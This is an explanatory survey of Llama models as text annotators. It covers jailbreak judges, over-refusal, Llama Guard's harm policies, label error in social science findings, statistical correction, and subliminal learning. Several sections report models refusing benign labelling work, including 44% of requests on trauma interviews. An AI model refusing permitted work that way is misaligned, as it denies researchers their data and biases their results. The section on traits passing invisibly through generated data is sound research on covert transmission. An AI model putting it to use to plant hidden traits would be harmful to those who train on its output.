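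The team used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from the relevant papers and confirm which ones pointed to a biological risk. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms, and the team flagged any document containing at least two of them. Llama 3.3 70B also labelled about 75,000 flagged web documents. These documents made up 30% of the training data for a small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, to review the flagged documents. The rest came from the expert-sorted papers, versions of papers rewritten by Llama 3.1 8B, and texts on other subjects.

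The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant papers in the test set. Its precision was 58% on text from the expert collections and 44% once the test included web documents. On web documents alone, precision was only 11%, judged by Llama's labels. The blocklist flagged 8.4% of all pretraining documents, so by Llama's labels just under 1% of the corpus was relevant and the false-alarm rate was about 7.5%.

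The quality of Llama's labels is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues refined the prompt until it did well on their validation data, but they had no expert labels for the web documents to compare with Llama's.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, and the results are indirect evidence that the filtering worked. Removing everything on the blocklist lowered the average score on questions about the unwanted biology from 39.7% to 29.9%, while the average on general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. When the classifier reviewed flagged documents in the last stage of training, the scores were 30.4% and 57.9%. Removing roughly eight harmless documents for each relevant one therefore did little measurable damage. However, the blocklist accounted for most of the effect, so these results are weak evidence of the accuracy of Llama's 75,000 labels.

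False alarms do more harm when text is scarce. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 label two million passages, mostly from old, out-of-copyright books and newspapers. It scored each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice. A neutral account of violence should have scored 0, but Llama was very sensitive to any description of a violent event. Deleting such passages could remove much of the reporting on wars. To avoid losing whole texts to false alarms, the team planned to add a warning to mildly toxic passages and rewrite the worst.

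To check the labels, the researchers compared models with human ratings of only 15 passages, and judged Llama to be well aligned with those ratings. Even if Llama had matched all 15, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%.

### How Llama 3 70B compares with human labels

The best-known comparison comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Researchers need a judge to decide whether the model's response was harmful. To choose one, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, had three experts label 200 jailbreak prompts and the responses to them, and added 100 harmless examples, many of which look harmful. The published rates imply that 110 of the 300 items were harmful and 190 were harmless.

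| Judge | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Agreement with the experts' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 70B | 6 | 22 | 90.7% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 19 | 90.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12 | 25 | 87.7% |
| First Llama Guard | 67 | 17 | 72.0% |

Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 differed by a single item overall, so the test shows that a downloadable model could replace a paid service for this job in 2024, but not which of the two is better. The experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time, so both models were somewhat worse than another expert would have been.

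A judge's accuracy depends on its prompt as well as on the model. For *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), two people labelled 2,000 responses without knowing which model had written them. Llama 3 70B's labels matched theirs more often when its prompt listed the kinds of harm to consider than when it used the JailbreakBench prompt. An older judge based on Llama 2 13B was about as accurate on these responses as the best version of Llama 3 70B, although its labels had matched the experts' on only 78.3% of the JailbreakBench items. A judge's rank on one set of responses is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on another.

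Newer models have since agreed with human experts as often as the experts agree with each other. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts agreed on 93.4% of 700 items, and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one of them on 97.1% and with the other on 94.9%. In *JALMBench* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model scored 1,080 items with an agreement of 0.913, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though all three could be wrong about the same items.

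Raw agreement can also look good when a judge adds almost nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared a version of Llama Guard with human labels on answers from five models. Agreement was 79.2% for both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, but kappa was 0.12 for Qwen3-8B and 0.34 for GPT-4.1-mini. For Qwen3-8B, chance would have produced about 76% agreement. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was 92.6% and kappa was 0.83. Llama Guard wrongly flagged many harmless answers, so an overall agreement rate would have hidden large differences between the models under test.

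### When the annotator refuses

An instruct model learns to refuse harmful requests, and it sometimes treats a request to label harmful text as one of them. Chao and colleagues had to write a new prompt because Llama 3 70B often refused to act as a judge when given an earlier one. The 8B model often refused even with the new prompt, so they left it out.

How often Llama refuses harmless requests depends on the task. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct harmless tasks on texts that were often sensitive. It refused 27.7% of requests to label a text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral and 24.0% of requests for keywords, but only 1.6% of requests to label each word's part of speech. The sentiment figure comes from a few dozen prompts, but the gap between it and the part-of-speech figure is too large to be due to chance.

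The model is more likely to refuse to label hostile texts than others, so the researcher can't make up for refusals by labelling more texts, as would be possible if they were random. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comments are hostile, and the model refuses to label 30% of these and 2% of the others. It labels 140 hostile comments and 784 others, so the hostile share appears to be about 15% instead of 20%.

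Refusals may remove a larger share of the texts about some groups than about others. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language. Refusal rates ranged from 3% to 32% depending on the model and dataset, counting answers that added moral advice as refusals. The team divided each target category's share of the refusals by its share of the data. The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. With an overall refusal rate of 20%, those ratios would mean losing about 33% of the texts about nationality but only 16% of those about gender and sex. The exact ratios may not carry over to labelling, since the models were asked to rewrite the texts.

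The most serious case involved interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, asked Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B to list the themes in short excerpts. The models refused 44% of the requests on average, and the material they left out concerned violence, sex and race, the subjects of the study. The best runs still matched all 11 themes that human readers had settled on. But a typical run listed about 3,000 themes, and only a tenth of them matched anything the readers had found, so matching all 11 is weak evidence that the models preserved the men's accounts.

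Refusals aren't always a problem. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and 70B refused at most 0.6% of requests to edit or draft posts on disputed topics, only some of which were offensive. The researchers dropped the refused requests, and doing so could hardly have changed their results.

A researcher should record each refusal as a separate outcome and report the range of results that the refused items could produce. In the example of 1,000 comments, the model refused 76. The hostile share is 14.0% if none of those were hostile and 21.6% if all were, a range that includes the true 20%. If 44% of the labels were missing, the range would be 44 points wide and nearly useless.

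Researchers who download the model's weights have another way around refusals. They can compare the probabilities of the tokens for "hostile" and "neutral" even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal. Llama Guard's score works in much the same way. People still need to check these labels, because the model may be less reliable on texts it would normally refuse to discuss.

### Whose definition of harm

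Llama Guard 3 applies Meta's written definitions, which can differ from what a researcher means by "harmful".

| Text | Likely result under Meta's definitions |
|---|---|
| An accurate answer that recommends a drug dose for a patient | Unsafe: specialised advice |
| A message that demeans people for being old | Not hate, because age isn't on the list of protected characteristics |
| A false claim about when polling stations close | Unsafe: elections |
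| A false claim that a candidate took bribes | Unsafe: defamation, not elections |
| A person's account of being beaten by a partner | Safe, because it doesn't encourage or endorse the violence |

The last row may explain a poor result in *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), which tested seven models on tweets about five kinds of violence. Llama Guard 3 labelled most of the tweets as normal or as defamation, and the researchers excluded it from further analysis because it performed so badly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct missed few of the violent tweets. Many tweets about violence report or condemn it, so Llama Guard 3 may have applied Meta's policy correctly but been unsuited to this task.

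Other companies define harmful text differently. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) describes a safety classifier that was also built from Llama 3.1 8B but uses NVIDIA's own 23 categories. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared Llama Guard, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma on the same answers. Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, but their kappas with ShieldGemma were only 0.47 and 0.48. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime, and more about chemical weapons and explosives. A dataset filtered with ShieldGemma would therefore keep more text on financial crime.

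General-purpose models also make different kinds of errors when they label harmful text. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that Zephyr missed harmful content while Mistral and Qwen flagged too much. Averaging the labels from several models could cancel some of these errors, but the result would still depend on which companies' models the researcher picked.

Users can switch off individual categories in Llama Guard 3, as a medical project would have to do for specialised advice. If a study needs a category that is missing, such as contempt for old people, it can't easily add one, and an instruct model with the study's own definition in its prompt is a better choice, provided it doesn't refuse. Meta also warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts that Llama Guard 3 lacks. For example, it can't tell whether a bribery claim is false if the trial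 took place after its training ended. Content labelling also can't detect a hidden trait that passes to a student model through harmless text.

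## Thirty-seven social science tasks: when label errors change the findings

Errors in a model's labels can make a social science finding wrong even if most of the labels are right. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 language models, four of them from the Llama 3 family, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%.

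### A false finding from accurate labels

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two newspapers, A or B, gets more hostile comments from readers. They collect 2,000 comments from each paper and have a Llama model label them. At both papers, 20% of the comments are actually hostile, and the model detects 90% of these. But newspaper B's readers are more sarcastic, and the model often mistakes sarcasm for hostility, so it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless comments at B and only 5% at A.

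| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments | 400 | 400 |
| Hostile comments detected | 360 | 360 |
| Harmless comments wrongly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Measured hostile share | 22% | 26% |
| Correct labels | 94% | 90% |

The usual test divides the difference between the two shares by its standard error:

z = (p_B − p_A) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ) = 0.04 / 0.0135 ≈ 3.0

Here p is the hostile share across both papers, 24%, and each n is 2,000. If the papers did not differ and the labels were correct, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in a thousand. Researchers usually call a result significant if that probability, the p-value, is below 5%, so the researcher would report that newspaper B has more hostile readers. The researcher could also correctly state that at least 90% of the labels were right.

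Collecting more comments makes the false gap more statistically significant. With 200 comments per paper, z would be 0.9 and the gap would look like chance, while with 20,000 z would be 9.4. The measured share is πR + (1 − π)F, where π is the true share, R the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The false gap is therefore 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.05), or 4 points, regardless of the number of comments.

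Errors that are equally common in both groups hide real differences instead, because they shrink the measured gap to R − F times the true gap. Suppose 20% of comments at one paper and 24% at the other are hostile, and at both papers the model detects 75% of hostile comments (R) and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones (F). The measured gap is then 2.4 points instead of 4, and z falls from 3.0 to 1.7, so the difference is no longer significant.

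Unequal errors can even reverse a finding. With 20,000 comments per paper and a true share of only 18% at B, the false-alarm rates from the first example give measured shares of 22% at A and 24.4% at B. The difference is highly statistically significant but in the wrong direction.

If the model misses at most 10% of hostile comments and wrongly flags at most 10% of harmless ones at each paper, its errors can create a gap of no more than 10 points between papers with the same true share of hostile comments. A measured gap of 25 points would then reflect a real difference, though the exact size of that difference would be uncertain.

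### How the 37 tasks worked

Baumann and colleagues took their tasks from 21 datasets that included tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey answers. In one task, the annotator decides whether a sentence from a British manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Other tasks concern hate speech, politeness, humour and misinformation. The team split tasks with several categories into yes-or-no questions, which made 250 in all.

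They then wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test with such labels, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half grouped the texts by information that came with the dataset, such as the author's sex, and the rest by whether the text contained a certain keyword.

Every model labelled the texts with five to seven reasonable prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The team ran 1.4 million regressions on them and checked whether each agreed with the regression on human labels. A conclusion could be wrong in three ways:

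- a false positive, where the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels don't;
- a miss, where only the human labels show one;
- a wrong sign, where both do, but in opposite directions.

The overall rate of wrong conclusions gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For Llama 3.1 70B, it is the average of 25.7% and 37.4% (32.4% + 5.0%), or 31.6%.

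| Annotator | False positives, where there is no difference | Misses, where there is one | Wrong signs, where there is one | Wrong conclusions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 43.8% | 9.5% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
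| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as GPT-4o, the best model in the study. The 1B model was barely better than random labels overall, but it often showed false differences, while random labels rarely show any.

Larger models missed fewer real differences and got the direction wrong less often, but the false-positive rate hardly changed with model size. For every Llama model, it was at least five times the 5% that the significance test is supposed to allow. Even when the 70B model's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimate of its size was off by 41.5% on average.

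How far to trust a significant result also depends on what share of the tested hypotheses are true. If half are true, the 70B model's rates imply that about a third of its significant findings are wrong. If only one in five is true, 63% of its significant findings are wrong. Most flagged documents can be harmless for the same reason when harmful ones are rare.

### Why accuracy was a poor guide

The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and on how a text frames an issue. The rate could be high even when the labels were mostly accurate. In one task on essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

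Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to find out what predicts a wrong conclusion. The regression explained only 15% of the total variation, and accuracy accounted for 7.7% of that, or about 1% of the total. This is consistent with the newspaper example, where the false finding came from a difference between two false-alarm rates that an overall accuracy score would have hidden. High agreement between human annotators did not predict a low rate of wrong conclusions either.

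Wrong conclusions were most common for borderline results. Where the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the false-positive rate was close to 70%. Counting some of these cases as errors is harsh, since p-values of 0.06 from human labels and 0.04 from Llama's are nearly the same result. But errors were also common far from the 0.05 threshold.

The study has other limits. The team treated the human labels as correct after removing texts on which the annotators disagreed, so the study has no figure comparable to the 31% for a human coder working alone. They also limited each answer to 20 tokens, too few for the models to reason before choosing a label. Newer models that do reason would probably make fewer errors, although the gain from 8B to 70B was only 5 points.

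Few researchers seem to check for these problems. The team reviewed 93 papers on using language models as annotators in social science, and 85 recommended it. More than half of those 85 did not discuss validating the model's labels.

### Choosing a convenient set-up

The rates above apply to honest researchers who pick one reasonable model and prompt. A dishonest researcher could try many and report the one that gives the desired result. Baumann and colleagues call both cases "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers vary their statistical analysis until they get a significant result.

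For 94.4% of hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, which include Llama 3.1 70B, a researcher could produce a false positive for 69.7% of hypotheses with no real difference.

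These figures look worse than they are, because each task had at least 90 combinations. If 90 independent tests each had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 99% chance of at least one. With 35 tests, about the number for the seven best models, the chance would be 83%. The actual rates were somewhat lower because the combinations all labelled the same texts and frequently agreed.

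The danger is that a researcher can easily try 90 set-ups without the published paper showing it. Getting 90 sets of human labels would require hiring and instructing coders repeatedly. The team recommends that researchers register their models and prompts before they start and report the results from all of them, so that readers can see whether a finding holds under most set-ups or only one.

### Same question, different wording

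Honest researchers also have to choose a prompt wording, and small changes to it can greatly affect accuracy. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and used each one to have Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. Llama's accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 75.6% depending on the prompt, and GPT-4o mini's from 54.6% to 80.8%. Temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling did not cause the differences.

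This is compatible with the regression by Baumann and colleagues, in which prompt style explained almost nothing, because that regression only compared broad types, such as detailed and brief prompts. No type was reliably better, but a particular wording could still do well or badly for reasons that are hard to predict.

Liu also had the models rate 1,200 political statements on a six-level scale of truthfulness, and concluded that wording matters much less when a task depends on factual knowledge. The results for this task, however, are better described as uniformly poor than as stable. Llama's average score for closeness to the right level varied only from 0.692 to 0.721, but an annotator that gave every statement the same middle rating would score 0.70 if the levels are evenly spaced. When Liu required exact matches, two prompts produced the same rating for only 46–71% of the statements.

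Liu proposes running several prompts and taking the most common label. For GPT-4o mini on the question-sorting task, average agreement was 0.71 between two single prompts and 0.95 between two majority votes of ten prompts each. Accuracy also rose by about 9%. Some of the agreement between majority votes may be artificial, because two groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts share five prompts on average.

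The vote requires ten times as much computation. Like the majority votes on maths answers, it can't correct a shared error, so it would probably repeat the false finding about newspaper B.

The order of the answer options also affects the labels, which is why WebOrganizer shuffled its categories. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, tested this with three Llama 3.1 models, which classified the main contribution of 816 biomedical papers as a hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li changed the order of the options, and in another test asked what the main contribution was not. Depending on the change, 10.5–25.4% of the 8B model's labels flipped, compared with an average of about 5% for the 405B model.

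Li then used the labels to test whether technical advances receive fewer citations than new findings, controlling for year and team size. The table shows the estimated difference in the logarithm of citations, with p-values in brackets.

| Annotator | Original prompt | One reordering of the options | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.060 (0.615) | −0.322 (0.010) | −1.206 (0.005) |
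| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.446 (0.009) | −0.268 (0.076) | −0.071 (0.690) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.189 (0.196) | −0.127 (0.346) | 0.038 (0.793) |

A researcher using the 70B model and the original prompt would report that technical advances get about 36% fewer citations, but would find no significant difference with the 405B model. The reversed question is a harsh test because its options combine two categories, which makes the task harder. Reordering the options doesn't change the task, but that alone made the 8B model's result significant.

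### Labelling many texts in one request

Researchers also choose how many texts to include in each request. Most send one text at a time and repeat the instructions with each. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, varied the number from 1 to 1,000, using 3,962 tweets that trained coders had labelled. They tested eight commercial models but no Llama models.

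Six of the eight models lost less than 2 points of accuracy with 100 tweets per request, and the cost fell by more than 80%. Two small OpenAI models lost 27–36 points with 250 or more tweets per request. Asking for up to ten different labels per tweet also did little harm, except with one of those two models. Pipal and colleagues estimate that combining requests lowers the cost of labeling 100,000 tweets with four labels each from about $337 to under $50 for a mid-priced model.

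Someone running a Llama model would save less by batching texts, because the software can store the instructions' keys and values and reuse them for every text. The original Llama 3 also has little room for large batches. A hundred tweets of 280 characters take up about 7,100 of its 8K tokens, before any instructions.

An average loss of 2 points in accuracy is small, but Pipal and colleagues did not measure whether it changes a study's conclusions. If most of the new errors fell on one group of texts, they could create a false difference between groups or hide a real one. A researcher who wants to combine texts should therefore label a few hundred both combined and separately, and compare the results for each group.

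### Compared with human coders

Researchers who don't use a model to label text often hire crowd workers, who are paid a small amount per label through a website. *Open-source LLMs for text annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from models and crowd workers with those of trained political science students on 11 tasks, using tweets and news articles. The original Llama 3 8B matched the students' labels more often than the crowd workers did in 10 of the 11 tasks. Llama 2 70B, a much larger model from the year before, did so in nine. On yes-or-no tasks, Llama 3 8B was about as good as GPT-4.

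Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether human labels are more useful as prompt examples or as fine-tuning data. Adding examples to the prompt helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Fine-tuning was more reliable, though the team did not try it with Llama 3. FLAN-T5 XL, a small open model from Google, became 7.7% more accurate on average with 50 labelled texts and 12.4% more accurate with 100. Llama 1 sometimes got worse at first and needed around 250. In *Prompt Refinement or Fine-tuning?*, Møller and Aiello (2025) compared methods on 23 tasks and also recommend fine-tuning.

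Models are also far cheaper and faster than human annotators. Alizadeh and colleagues put the cost of a GPT-3.5 label at about a thirtieth of a crowd worker's. A person spending 30 seconds on each of the 4,000 newspaper comments would need 33 hours. If each comment and its prompt came to 300 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B could read them all in about seven minutes on one GPU at the rate assumed earlier. Researchers can also repeat the job later with the same weights if they use a downloaded model.

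Human labels contain errors too. On the tweets that Pipal and colleagues used, the two trained coders disagreed on 6–21% of the labels, depending on the task. A human coder who misread the sarcasm at newspaper B would produce the same false finding as Llama. And some research questions involve millions of texts, too many for any team to read.

Models have less of an advantage when labels are complicated. Lin and Zhang (2025, *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*) compared GPT-4 with an existing human-coded database of protests in the *New York Times*. GPT-4 was good at deciding whether police were present, but relatively poor at choosing among many categories or assigning several labels to one article.

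### Correcting the count with a random sample

Lin and Zhang recommend that people label 100 to 200 randomly chosen texts to find the best prompt, and another 100 to 200 to measure its accuracy. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain that the two samples must be separate because, when a researcher tries several prompts on the same texts, the highest score is probably partly due to luck and so will be too high.

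Even so, a check on 200 comments would probably miss the problem in the newspaper example. With 100 comments from each paper, the researcher would expect four false alarms at A and eight at B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy would be about 92%, and the researcher would go ahead with the labels.

A better use of the human labels is to correct the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method that measures the model's average error on a sample with human labels and subtracts it from the model's estimate. For a mean or a share, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula as

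estimate = λ × (1/U) Σ f(x) + (1/L) Σ [ y − λ f(x) ]

The first sum runs over the U texts that only the model has labelled, and the second over the L texts that people have labelled too. The model's label is f(x) and the human label is y, each 1 for hostile and 0 for harmless. The constant λ sets how much weight the model's labels get. At λ = 0, the formula gives the average of the human labels.

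Suppose people label a random 500 of the 2,000 comments from each newspaper, and take λ = 1. At newspaper A, the 500 should include 100 hostile comments, of which the model misses 10, and 400 harmless ones, of which it wrongly flags 20. The average of y − f(x) is (10 − 20)/500, or −2%, so the corrected share is 22% − 2% = 20%. At newspaper B, the model misses 10 and wrongly flags 40, so the correction is −6% and the corrected share is 26% − 6% = 20%, which removes the false difference between the two newspapers.

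These are averages, and any real sample will vary around them. The standard errors show by how much.

| Method | Expected difference between the papers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 4.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 500 human labels per paper alone | 0 | 2.5 points |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| Corrected, best λ (0.59 for A, 0.50 for B) | 0 | 1.9 points |

The correction removes the bias for any fixed λ, however bad the model is. But the corrected estimate is much more precise than one from the human labels alone only if λ is well chosen and the model is fairly accurate. With a model that detected 60% of hostile comments and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, even the best λ would reduce the standard error by 5%.

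Design-based supervised learning does much the same for regressions. It starts with a predicted label for every text. Where there is also a human label, it adds the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling. If people label a quarter of the texts, each error they find counts four times, to represent the errors in the texts they did not read. The researcher has to know those probabilities, so a convenience sample won't work. Fang and colleagues list free software for both methods, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

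Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, which has human annotators label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong. Without a correction, using the model's labels alone or mixing them with human ones gave false-positive rates of 30–38%. Confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially.

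However, correction increased the share of real differences that were missed, by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing. A hundred labels are often too few to detect a real difference, and a valid method has to reflect that uncertainty. Analyses that use uncorrected labels detect more of the real differences partly because they produce significant results so readily.

Once there were 1,000 human labels, they did better alone, on average, than any combination of human and model labels. About 20% of conclusions overall were still wrong, even though every human label was correct by definition, because a sample of 1,000 texts can give a different answer from the full dataset. When there were very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model helped.

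The size of the datasets may explain much of this result. None had more than about 10,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels already covered a good part of each, and the model's labels could add little. In the newspaper example, if 20% of the comments at newspaper A and 24% at B really are hostile, a researcher without a model needs about 1,700 human labels from each paper for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the best correction, the researcher needs about 1,300 if each paper has only 2,000 comments, but about 650 if each has hundreds of thousands.

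## Subliminal learning: traits that pass through generated data

Some effects of generated data can't be detected by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, which contained no words, and the copy began to name owls as its favourite animal.

Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student start from the same weights. Some Llama 3 datasets meet that condition, including Magpie-Air, which Llama 3 8B Instruct generated and Xu and colleagues used to train Llama 3 8B Base.

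### From number lists to a favourite animal

Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, through a fine-tuning service that is no longer available. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) therefore repeated the number experiment on open-weight models, using the original code.

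The teacher is an instruct model with a system prompt such as "You love owls". It is given a short list of numbers and adds up to ten more. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Each teacher writes 30,000 answers, and the team keeps 10,000 of them. The student, another copy of the same model, trains on the lists without the system prompt. A control student trains on lists that the model wrote with no prompt about animals, because training on numbers could change which animals a model names. Both students then answer neutral questions about their favourite animal.

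The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training and in 67.7% after training on numbers generated by a copy that favored cats. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested politicians. Their control student named Donald Trump about 0.06% of the time, while the student of a teacher that favored Trump named him about 78% of the time.

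The effect also varies across animals and models. Qwen students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma 3 4B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. The team used Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the students' answers were valid. The valid share of Qwen's answers about animals fell from about 99% to 50%, so the training had disturbed how the model answered as well as which animal it named.

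Inspecting the numbers does little to reveal the teacher's trait. The team trained a simple classifier to separate the control lists from those of a teacher model with a preference for pandas, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Ordinary text can also transmit preferences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this by having a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase unrelated text. GPT-4.1 nano named dolphins in 53.1% of answers after training on these paraphrases, compared with 34.0% after training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. Teachers with a preference for dogs or flies had no significant effect.

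### Why shared weights matter

A model trained on its own unfiltered text doesn't change on average, because the pushes on its parameters cancel out. That was the likely reason the 405B model gained nothing from its own code. Now suppose the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, with parameters that differ by a small amount δ. Its probability for a response y is then roughly π(y|x) × [1 + δ·∇log π(y|x)], where π is the student's probability. The pushes no longer cancel, and what remains is

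Σ π(y|x) [δ·∇log π(y|x)] ∇log π(y|x)

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take its dot product with δ:

Σ π(y|x) [δ·∇log π(y|x)]² ≥ 0

A weighted sum of squares can't be negative, so a small enough step moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) outline in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

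A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how training on numbers can also transfer an unrelated trait. Let its number output be a + 2b and its owl score 3b. If the teacher differs from the student only in that its b is 0.1 higher, its number output is 0.2 higher and its owl score 0.3 higher. The smallest parameter change that matches the student's number output to the teacher's raises a by 0.04 and b by 0.08. This also raises the student's owl score by 0.24, although the training used only the number output. If another model had the same number output but an owl score of 2a − b, the same training would leave that score unchanged.

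The proof covers only a small change in the parameters. It doesn't establish that the student will ever name an owl, and it doesn't rule out transfer between unrelated models.

Blank and colleagues measured how the trait prompt shifted the teacher's activations, the values a model computes on the way to its output. The average shift is a steering vector, which can be added to another copy's activations to change its behaviour. When they added it to a model with no trait prompt, the numbers that model wrote still transmitted the trait. The student's activations shifted in a similar direction during training, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect. For four of 16 animals, the vector didn't change the model's answers, and those four preferences didn't transfer.

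### Conflicting results on Llama

The evidence on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is mixed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether number lists could transmit preferences for cats, eagles and wolves to the model, and found almost no transfer. Blank and colleagues transmitted a preference for tigers to the same model using filtered paraphrases of ordinary instruction data.

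Training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to each one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 correction has only 65,536 trainable numbers. Nief and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen peaked at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called the effect an artifact of LoRA.

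Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each rank, the peak disappeared and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 number lists, a Qwen student trained with a rank-1 correction named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% when all its weights were trainable. With 500,000 different lists, the preference also passed strongly to a student with all weights trainable. Training all the weights therefore doesn't guarantee safety for datasets as large as Magpie's, and Llama might show more transfer with better-tuned settings.

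A test can also miss a trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training. One of the Qwen students in the Nief study named cats in 39.0% of answers with its training system prompt, 2.6% with an empty system prompt, and 1.0% with one that called the model ChatGPT.

### Teachers of another size or family

Many Llama datasets are generated by a 70B or 405B teacher and used to train an 8B student, which can't share its teacher's weights. In the closest test, which used Qwen2.5 models, Blank and colleagues trained students of five sizes on numbers generated by a single 7B teacher with a preference for cats.

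| Student | Named cats before training | Named cats after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Only the 7B student acquired the preference. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo, a different family, also failed in both directions.

Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than transfer within the same model. They tested thousands of combinations of settings on Pythia, a family of small base models built for research. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage points. Between models of 160 and 410 million parameters, 18% of the students beat every control, with a median gain of 1.9 points.

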